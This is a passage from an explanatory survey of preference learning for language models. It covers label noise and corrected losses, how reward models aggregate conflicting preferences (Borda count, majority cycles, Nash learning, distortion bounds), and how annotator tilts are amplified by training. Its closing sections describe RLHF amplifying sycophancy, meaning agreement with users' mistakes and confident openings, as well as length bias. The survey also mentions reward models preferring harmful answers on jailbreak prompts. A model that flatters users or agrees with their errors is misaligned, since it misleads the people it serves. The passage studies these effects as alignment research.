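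Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, provide theory for DPO and similar methods. They model examples as two clusters with opposite preferences and flip each training label with probability $\varepsilon$. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of new pairs in the wrong order stays close to zero until $\varepsilon$ gets near 50%, given enough data. For less separated clusters, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to

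$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Flipping 20% of labels then multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 2.8, flipping 30% by about 6, and flipping 40% by 25. The same formula may explain why developers usually buy one label per pair. If annotators are right 84% of the time, a three-person vote cuts the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 1.6 but triples the cost of each pair.

Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements that describe an AI system's dispositions. As predicted, accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the set whose positive and negative examples lay further apart in the model's internal representation. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the examples more clearly and tolerated more noise. Im and Li's guarantee covers only the order of pairs, so the gaps can still be distorted, as in the first table.

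### Errors that depend on the pair or lean one way

All of this assumes that a flip is equally likely on every pair and in both directions. Suppose instead that 20% of the choices that should go to a shorter answer go to the longer one, and that no errors occur in the other direction. If the two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by 0.41. The longer answer still scores higher when it is up to half a point worse, whereas random flips at the same rate would leave the better answer ahead. More data only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order, and taking the majority of five labels raises the longer answer's share of wins between equally good answers from 60% to 68%.

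Label noise can also give a reward model a bias that the noise itself does not have. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were swapped. With half swapped, the labels held no information, but the model still ranked answers partly by length.

Wu also tested errors concentrated on particular pairs by swapping 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest score gaps or on those with the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs reversed 23% of the smaller model's preferences and left the signal largely intact. Swapping the close pairs reversed 40%, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%). Annotators are more likely to err on close pairs, but the test exaggerates the danger. Someone who cannot tell two answers apart will guess and be right half the time, whereas Wu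 swapped the label on every close pair he selected.

### How many labels are wrong?

Nobody knows the error rate of a real preference dataset, because measuring it would require knowing the right answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite a usual range for the error rate of 20% to 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that rates from 5% to 20% cover most real annotation, so the two ranges meet only at 20%.

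In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the label noise rates with Cleanlab, a software library for finding label errors. Cleanlab predicts each label with a model that wasn't trained on that label, and flags the label if the model predicts a different one with enough confidence.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels | Flagged |
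|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Votes on Reddit comments | 355,456 | 47.77% |

A model flags a label when it doubts it, but the model may be wrong, or the label may record an unusual but sincere preference. The 39% figure for HH-RLHF probably also reflects how the labels were prepared. Pan and colleagues study labels on single answers, and their 321,600 labels are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the dataset's training set, which suggests that they split each comparison into a "good" answer and a "bad" one. A mediocre answer that beat a terrible one would then count as good, and a model that saw it alone would reasonably doubt the label. Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed about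 63% of the time. If error explained all their disagreement, each group would be wrong about 25% of the time, well short of 39%.

Low figures, by contrast, can understate how many labels are wrong. If annotators consistently favour long answers, a model can learn to predict that habit, and Cleanlab is then unlikely to flag the resulting labels. The 3.58% figure for HelpSteer therefore does not show that 96% of its labels are right.

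Even deliberately introduced label errors are hard to detect. *PLC-DPO* (2026) presents a training method that estimates the probability that each label is wrong. When 20% of labels were flipped on purpose, the average estimate was 0.473 for flipped labels and 0.197 for the others. A randomly chosen flipped label got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because unflipped labels were four times as common, they accounted for more than 60% of the estimated number of wrong labels, although some of them may have been wrong from the start.

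People do not reliably notice wrong labels either. Wu asked 50 participants to choose between two answers and then justify their choice. In 200 cases, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went undetected for months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

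### Correcting the loss

If developers know the flip rate, they can include it in the training loss. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the recorded loser. The corrected loss is

$$L = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The reward model now has to predict the recorded choice, flips included, so it can keep a large gap between two answers' scores even when some labels contradict it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to this correction with a flip rate of 5%. Wang, Liu and colleagues derive an equivalent loss and a matching version for DPO.

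The correction also reduces the effect of labels that contradict the reward model's scores. With a 20% correction, the gradient from a label that contradicts a score gap of 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.23, and for a gap of 6 it falls from almost 1 to 0.007. This makes a good reward model less sensitive to labeling slips, but it also makes a model's confident mistakes harder to correct with accurate labels.

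The method depends on the flip rate, which developers have to guess. If the true gap is 4 and the true flip rate is 20%, a developer who assumes 19% recovers a gap of 3.4, one who assumes 21% recovers 6.6, and one who assumes 22% finds that no finite gap fits the data. Wang, Liu and colleagues treat the rate as a setting to tune and prove that guessing too high does no harm. Their proof assumes that without noise everyone would choose the same answer, so that a larger gap is always better. It does not guarantee an accurate gap when annotators have real doubts.

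*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes another correction for DPO, which subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the flips, this corrected loss equals the loss on clean data. At a flip rate of 20%, its two terms have weights of 1.33 and −0.33. At 40% the weights are 3 and −2, so individual labels have much more influence and training becomes less stable. At 50% the denominator is zero, so the correction is undefined.

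A single flip rate also ignores that some pairs are harder to judge than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate a rate that varies with the content and the relation between the two answers. But the data alone cannot always distinguish flipped labels from real disagreement. If annotators choose $A$ 60% of the time, they may be divided with no flips, or they may all prefer $A$ with 40% of their choices flipped. The estimate therefore depends on further assumptions about how flips arise.

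*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trains against the least favourable preference probability within a set distance of the observed one, so it does not need the flip rate. The adjustment is large when votes are split and disappears when they are unanimous. The method needs several votes per pair or a judge that gives probabilities, because with one yes-or-no choice per pair it reduces to ordinary DPO.

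### Leaving out doubtful labels

Developers can also drop or reverse the labels that look wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels made it better.

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the labels and predicted scores of similar answers. It leaves out the labels that match worst and trains only on the share of the data that Cleanlab estimates is clean. With 20% of labels flipped, reward models trained this way had a mean squared error 24% lower than ordinary ones on HelpSteer and 36% lower on PKU-SafeRLHF. The gains were smaller when the reward models were used to train a policy. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content, the share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% for one model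 and from 95.3% to 96.5% for another.

SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels are more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones. Labels deliberately flipped at a set rate mostly fit that assumption, but a shared bias does not, because it gives similar answers the same wrong label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise resembling a systematic pattern could make the method fail.

### Estimating which annotators to trust

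When several people judge the same pairs, developers can weight their votes by reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, estimates how often each annotator matches them, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. If an annotator who is right 90% of the time then picks $B$ and two others, each right 60% of the time, pick $A$, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of $B$.

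Huang and colleagues estimated that MultiPref's 227 annotators had an average reliability of 0.646, where 1 is perfect. The lowest scores came mainly from people who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers used the position of each judgment in the record as a stand-in for the annotator's identity, which weakens any conclusion about individual annotators in that dataset.

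They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref with DPO and had an LLM judge compare its answers with those of a GPT-4 model, adjusting for length. The win rate was 35.6% with ordinary majority labels, 35.8% with their method minus the reliability estimates, and 38.3% with the full method. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the gain was only about one point, and a second benchmark showed a loss of similar size. The method also classed 29% of pairs as ties, up from 12%, and excluded ties from training, so some of the benefit may come from dropping contested pairs. Simply removing the pairs annotators felt least confident about gave a win rate of 36.1%.

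The calculation assumes that each pair has one true preference, and it scores annotators by how well they match the preference reconstructed from the group. Someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that prefers long ones will get a low reliability score even if they make no mistakes.

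## Can one score stand for many people's preferences?

Even if annotators never slipped, a reward model would have to combine the choices of people who want different things. Suppose that 80% of users prefer answer $B$ to answer $A$ by 0.1 units of utility, a measure of how much good an answer does someone. The other 20% prefer $A$ by 0.9. On average $A$ is better, by

$$0.2 \times 0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.10.$$

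If everyone chooses carefully and sincerely, $B$ wins 80% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it $\ln 4$ (about 1.39) higher. Collecting more data only makes that lead more certain.

Calling this a mistake assumes that one person's 0.9 and another's 0.1 lie on a common scale, and that the average is the right standard. Someone who thinks each person should have one vote, however strongly they feel, will say that $B$ should win. Developers who fit a single score are adopting a rule for settling such conflicts, often without realising it.

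### How random choices reveal strength of preference

The result changes if people choose somewhat randomly. Suppose each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own and picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(\beta \times \text{gap})$. Here $\beta$ measures how sharply people distinguish between answers and has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. The share of comparisons that $A$ wins is

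$$P(A) = 0.2\,\sigma(0.9\beta) + 0.8\,\sigma(-0.1\beta).$$

| Sharpness $\beta$ | Minority choosing A | Majority choosing A | Overall share for A | Score lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.8% | 45.0% | 53.2% | A by 0.13 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 37.8% | 50.0% | None |
| 10 | 99.99% | 26.9% | 41.5% | B by 0.34 |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 20% | B by 1.39 |

At $\beta = 2$, the majority care so little that they choose almost at random, while the minority choose $A$ fairly reliably. Their choices therefore carry some information about strength of preference, and the answer that is better on average wins. As people's choices become less noisy, the majority's mild preference shows up more clearly, but the rate at which the minority choose $A$ cannot rise above 100%. Randomly flipping choices at a fixed rate would not help in this way, because the flips would be equally common for strong and weak preferences.

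### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or, possibly, the instructions they followed or the day of the week. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices will give that information a lower score, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of advice they need.

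Their main theorem identifies the rule that the reward model applies in such cases. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who choose answer $a$ over answer $b$. The Borda count of $a$, named after a voting rule, is its average win rate against all the answers in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

The fitted score ranks answers in the same order as their Borda counts, which are their average win rates. Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate matches the recorded one. Raising an answer's score raises all its predicted win rates, so the answer with the higher recorded average must end up with the higher score.

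The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, so a best fit always exists. It does not assume that anyone's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show what happens when some answers appear more often than others. The ranking then follows each answer's win rate against the particular mix of answers that the developers sampled. In one of their examples, two equally large groups assign these utilities:

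| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The second answer beats the first in 50.2% of direct comparisons, but the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it 52% of the time. If the third answer makes up 2% of the samples and the other two share the rest equally, the second ranks highest. If the third makes up 4%, the first ranks highest. No amount of extra data stops the ranking from depending on how often the third answer is sampled.

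To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda order on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. For half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the samples from one option to another was enough to change the order. The study used survey options rather than chatbot answers.

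Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60% of them rank three answers in the order $A$, $B$, $C$, and 40% rank them $B$, $A$, $C$. Averaged over the other two answers, $A$ wins 80% of its comparisons and $B$ wins 70%, so $A$ scores highest. If the 40% pretend to prefer $C$ to $A$, the average for $A$ falls to 60% and $B$ scores highest. Contractors may have little to gain from this, but users who rate a product they rely on could benefit.

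The same numbers can arise when everyone ranks honestly. If $C$ is a slightly worse copy of $B$, the 40% who prefer $B$ to $A$ will rank the answers $B$, $C$, $A$. $A$ wins 60% of the comparisons when $A$ and $B$ are the only answers, but adding $C$ puts $B$ ahead.

### Is the right order enough?

Defenders can reply that the Bradley–Terry model does not have to be true, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. The Borda theorem partly supports this reply. If everyone has the same tastes and chooses the better of two answers more often when the gap in quality is larger, the fitted score gives the right order, regardless of exactly how the size of the gap affects their choices.

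Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the score can also rank answers by average utility when people differ. Under a mild further condition, it does so if individuals' deviations from the average utility of each answer are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer. This assumption is plausible for deviations caused by passing moods and idiosyncratic errors. It fails in the Pell Grant example because a few people care about that information far more than anyone cares about the alternative.

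Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of every gap between them. So does any comparison of average scores. For example, a policy that scores 20 on 30% of its answers and 0 on the rest has a higher average than a policy that always scores 5. Its average is 6, but it would lose about 70% of the comparisons between them.

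### Majority cycles

Sometimes there is no right order for a score to learn. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each group is perfectly consistent. Yet two thirds of people prefer $A$ to $B$, two thirds prefer $B$ to $C$, and two thirds prefer $C$ to $A$. To reproduce those majorities, a Bradley–Terry model would need a gap of $\ln 2$ in each comparison, which adds up to $3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$ around the circle. But the gaps between any three scores add up to zero:

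$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0.$$

The best fit gives all three answers the same score. Three clear majorities then look the same to the policy as complete indifference.

This cycle is the central example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). A reward model first converts an answer into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes the score from that list. A coarse representation gives different answers the same numbers, so the model cannot score them differently. A finer one distinguishes them, but it can also expose cycles that no score can fit. Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable part of the training loss accordingly:

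$$L(r) - L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)}_{\text{distinctions lost}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r)\big)}_{\text{conflicts no score can fit}}.$$

Here $L^*$ is the loss of a model that predicts every win rate exactly, $\bar p$ is the true win rate for a pair, $\tilde p$ is the average win rate over all pairs with the same representation, and $\Delta r$ is the gap in scores. Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on both terms. A finer representation lowers the bound on the first term but raises the bound on the second.

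A finer representation does not make the best possible reward model worse, because the model could ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before. In the three-way cycle, for example, the avoidable loss is 0.057 per comparison whether the model confuses two of the answers or distinguishes all three. Only the division of that loss between the terms changes. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail, on synthetic data and on datasets about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The cycles alone cannot produce this pattern, so limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores must explain it.

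It is unclear how common majority cycles are in real preference data. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but the proof applies to a mathematical model of preferences, not to recorded choices.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One way to handle cycles is to stop giving each answer its own score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two answers together and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest rival $\pi'$:

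$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat in more than half of comparisons. In the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave the same answer would lose to one of the other answers in two thirds of comparisons.

The Nash policy is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose combined preferences form the same kind of cycle. If one type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, a reward model scores one answer slightly above the others, and a policy fully optimised against it without a KL penalty always gives that answer. If the type makes up slightly more than a third, the policy always gives a different answer. The Nash policy gives each answer between 32% and 35% of the time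 when the type's share is one percentage point above or below a third.

The win rate between two answers does not depend on how often the developers sampled them, so with enough data the preference model also avoids the sampling problem of Borda count. However, training needs an opponent as well as the policy. Munos and colleagues build one by blending the current policy with its starting model, so they do not have to store old versions. A policy that randomises may also give two people different answers to the same question.

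Nash learning does not solve the problem in the opening example. With only two answers and no KL penalty, it always gives the one that wins more than half of the comparisons. At $\beta = 10$ that answer is $B$, as it is for an ordinary reward model.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can become. In their model each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses with sharpness $\beta$. The distortion of a training method is the worst possible ratio

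$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}},$$

given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. To put the opening example on this scale, suppose that the minority value $A$ at 0.9 and $B$ at 0, and the majority value $B$ at 0.1 and $A$ at 0. The averages are 0.18 for $A$ and 0.08 for $B$, so a policy that always gives $B$ has a ratio of 2.25.

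If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many answers. Nash learning achieves this guarantee, with or without a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model. Without such a limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of that expression, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$.

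| Sharpness $\beta$ | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

To prove that some loss is unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues construct a population that splits 50–50 on every pair of answers. Suppose that $\beta = 10$ and that 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The special answer is about five times as good as any other on average, but the comparisons don't reveal which answer it is, so any method that relies on them can do no better than guessing.

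With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and almost everyone values answer $C$ at 1, $A$ at 0.1 and $B$ at 0, while one person in 5,000 values $B$ at 1 and the other two answers at 0. On average, $A$ is about 500 times as good as $B$, and it wins 73% of their direct comparisons. Both nearly always lose to $C$, but that one person in 5,000 gives $B$ slightly more wins against $C$ (0.025% of comparisons) than $A$ gets (0.022%). If most of the data consists of comparisons with $C$, $B$ therefore scores higher than $A$. If the starting model also almost never produces $C$ and the KL limit is tight, the policy is left to produce either $A$ or $B$, and it produces $B$.

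For this to happen, $C$ has to appear in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as $A$ or $B$, even though the starting model hardly ever produces it. Distortion measures the worst case over all populations, so it does not estimate the loss in a typical one. If developers can also correlate the choice of the two answers in a pair, no function of $\beta$ bounds the distortion of RLHF. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how large the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, which is closer to normal practice.

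### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of how people choose.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a simple proof that hidden types of annotator can be undetectable. If half of the annotators have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every pair of answers splits 50–50, as it would if all the annotators were indifferent. When each annotator makes only one comparison, collecting more comparisons will never distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one.

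Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons can miss. Suppose one camp scores three answers 2, 0 and −2, and the other scores them −2, 0 and 2. Each camp usually picks its own favourite, so the middle answer wins only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per person can identify the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires infinitely many people, sufficiently varied answers, and utilities that are weighted sums of known features, but nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a chatbot's answer.

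*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three causes of an even split. People may waver between the answers, they may firmly disagree with each other, or they may have no preference but be forced to choose by the form. A developer might average out wavering, personalise answers for firm camps, and ask a better question where nobody has a preference, but anonymous forced choices look identical in all three cases.

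Repeat choices can put a number on lasting disagreement. If $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often one person contradicts their own earlier choice, then

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 for no lasting disagreement to 1 for a firm, even split. If two people disagree 40% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 30% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.2. Allowing annotators to abstain reveals how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat choices on a smaller subset of the data. Their formula assumes that a person's second answer depends only on their tastes, so annotators who remember what they chose the first time will make lasting disagreement look larger than it is.

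If we know who made each choice, we can even rank the options by average utility. Shirali and colleagues consider a panel with one member from each group and keep only the pairs on which the whole panel agrees. If each member follows a Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for $A$ rather than $B$ depend on the sum of the members' utility gaps between the two, which has the same sign as the average gap. A panel for the opening example would have four members of the majority and one of the minority. At $\beta = 10$, a unanimous panel is 148 times as likely to favour $A$ as $B$, even though $B$ wins most individual comparisons. However, only about one panel in 190 is unanimous.

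Shirali and colleagues tested this method on Anthropic's dataset, replacing the real choices with those of three simulated groups who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model correctly ordered 89.6% of test pairs by average utility, while one trained on unanimous choices correctly ordered 93.9%. They also prove that with more than three groups, a loss that trains the policy directly on such panels can recover the best policy only if it discards every split vote.

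### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a less demanding change that uses the same comparisons as before. Their distributional reward models predict a range of possible scores for each answer, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities for a set of fixed values. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's dataset, in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They did not label the comparisons by instruction for the models. The table shows how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

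| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
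| Fixed values, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the value that an answer has a 99% chance of exceeding, according to the model's predictions. Predicting a spread did not help by itself, and both models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks when they used average scores. The improvement came from penalising contested answers, which lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two percentage points compared with the standard model. The experiment tested the reward models' choices between existing answers, not the behaviour of a policy trained on those reward models.

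A cautious score suits safety because harmful answers are often the ones people disagree about. For ordinary differences of taste, it can favour either side. In the opening example, suppose $A$ is worth 0 to everyone, while $B$ is worth 0.1 to the majority and −0.9 to the minority. A cautious score favours $A$. If instead $B$ is worth 0 to everyone, while $A$ is worth −0.1 to the majority and 0.9 to the minority, it favours $B$. Each person has the same preference between $A$ and $B$ in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from those choices alone which case applies.

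### Separate scores for different people

Personalised reward models use the annotator's identity directly. Training a full model for each person would require far too much data, so researchers often assume that a few shared patterns explain most differences in taste. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses a low-rank model of this kind. It learns a small number $K$ of basic scores $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from everyone's choices and gives person $n$ a weighted sum:

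$$r_n(y) = w_{n1}v_1(y) + \cdots + w_{nK}v_K(y).$$

Once the basic scores are fixed, adding a new person only requires estimating $K$ weights. Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough. But the original training data must record who made each choice, and the weights cannot represent tastes that the basic scores do not cover. The basic scores are also hard to interpret, so developers may not know what a person's weights mean.

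Chidambaram and colleagues instead group annotators into types. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with one copy of the policy per type. It uses how well each copy predicts an annotator's choices to estimate how likely that annotator is to belong to each type. It then retrains the copies with those estimates as weights, and repeats both steps. The method needs enough information about each annotator to tell the types apart. Shirali and colleagues object that it is complex and isn't guaranteed to find the right types.

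Personalisation is also inappropriate for some questions, because a widely accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than what an individual wants to read, as Shirali and colleagues point out. A developer who needs one policy for everyone still has to combine the personal scores, and Shirali and colleagues recommend averaging them. At $\beta = 10$ the minority's score gap in the opening example is 9 in favour of $A$ and the majority's is 1 in favour of $B$, so the average favours $A$ by 1. Averaging works here because everyone in the example is equally consistent. Someone who chooses more erratically has smaller fitted gaps and so has less influence on the average, even if they care just as much.

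Some researchers would rather protect the group that does worst. Maximising the lowest score among groups is unreliable, because comparisons do not fix the zero point of anyone's scores. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the largest regret, which is how much a group loses compared with the policy that suits it best. In the opening example, ignoring the KL penalty, their method would give $A$ 90% of the time, and both groups would lose 0.09 on average. The result would be the same whether the minority were 20% of users or one in a million.

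### Choosing a voting rule openly

Fitting a single score already amounts to a Borda vote, so developers could instead choose a voting rule deliberately. Freedman's system assembles a jury of personalised reward models at the time of use. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. This takes more computation than using one score, but people can inspect the rule and the jury's members, and change them without retraining the language model.

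Researchers compare voting rules by the properties, or axioms, they satisfy. Condorcet consistency requires a rule to pick the answer that beats every other answer by majority, if there is one. Independence of clones requires that adding a near-copy of an answer does not change the outcome. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes, is independent of clones. Freedman mainly uses it for this reason, since language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers. In the earlier example with a near-copy of $B$, instant-runoff voting would still choose $A$. So would Copeland's method, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority.

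No rule satisfies every desirable axiom. In Freedman's experiments with simulated annotators, whose values were modelled on the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, both the voting rule and the composition of the jury could change the winner substantially. Developers can also train a single score to satisfy some axioms. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the score follow the majority's order whenever majority preferences form a consistent order. None of these voting rules would choose $A$ in the opening example, because a ranking shows that the minority prefer $A$ but not by how much.

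## Do people choose the answer that is actually better?

Annotators can be careful, consistent and unanimous and still choose the worse answer. When a mistake looks right to almost everyone, asking another annotator or taking a majority vote does not correct it. Changing the voting rule does not help either, because voting rules resolve disagreements and the annotators already agree.

People can choose the worse answer when it is wrong in a way they miss, such as a false date, a program that fails on unusual input, or encouragement to go through with a bad plan. In those cases their choice is only evidence of quality, and it can mislead in the same direction every time. The objection makes little sense for some other prompts. If readers consistently enjoy one poem more than another, it is hard to say what else would make the other one better.

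### How a small tilt becomes a habit

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers and, 55% of the time, pick the one that opens more confidently. With enough data, a Bradley–Terry reward model gives the confident opening a bonus of $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$.

A bonus of 0.20 is small compared with the gap between a good answer and a bad one, but full optimisation under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a confident opening by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. If 20% of the starting model's answers open confidently and the answers are otherwise equal, that share changes as follows:

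| KL weight $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Answers with a confident opening |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers to a prompt have some feature, full optimisation changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

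where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with and without the feature, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Training cannot change a feature that the starting model always or never shows, because $p(1-p)$ is then zero. Otherwise the direction depends on which group has the higher average, and at a small $\beta$ a few top-scoring answers dominate that average.

Stronger optimisation can therefore reverse the effect of training. Suppose every answer that corrects a user's mistake scores 1, while 99% of answers that agree with the mistake score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Training at $\beta = 1$ makes agreement rarer, but the stronger optimisation at $\beta = 0.5$ makes it far more common. A developer who tested only at $\beta = 1$ would wrongly expect agreement to become rarer at $\beta = 0.5$ too.

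### Length

The best-documented bias is towards longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three datasets, starting from Llama-7B, an early open language model. They measured length in tokens, which are words or word fragments.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Annotators | Upvotes on a technical forum | Model prompted to write a good and a bad answer |
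| Pairs won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT is the only one of the three datasets that records annotators' choices, and the annotators favoured longer answers only slightly. Yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length, and training the policy on those scores more than doubled the length of its answers. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, they found almost no gain in reward.

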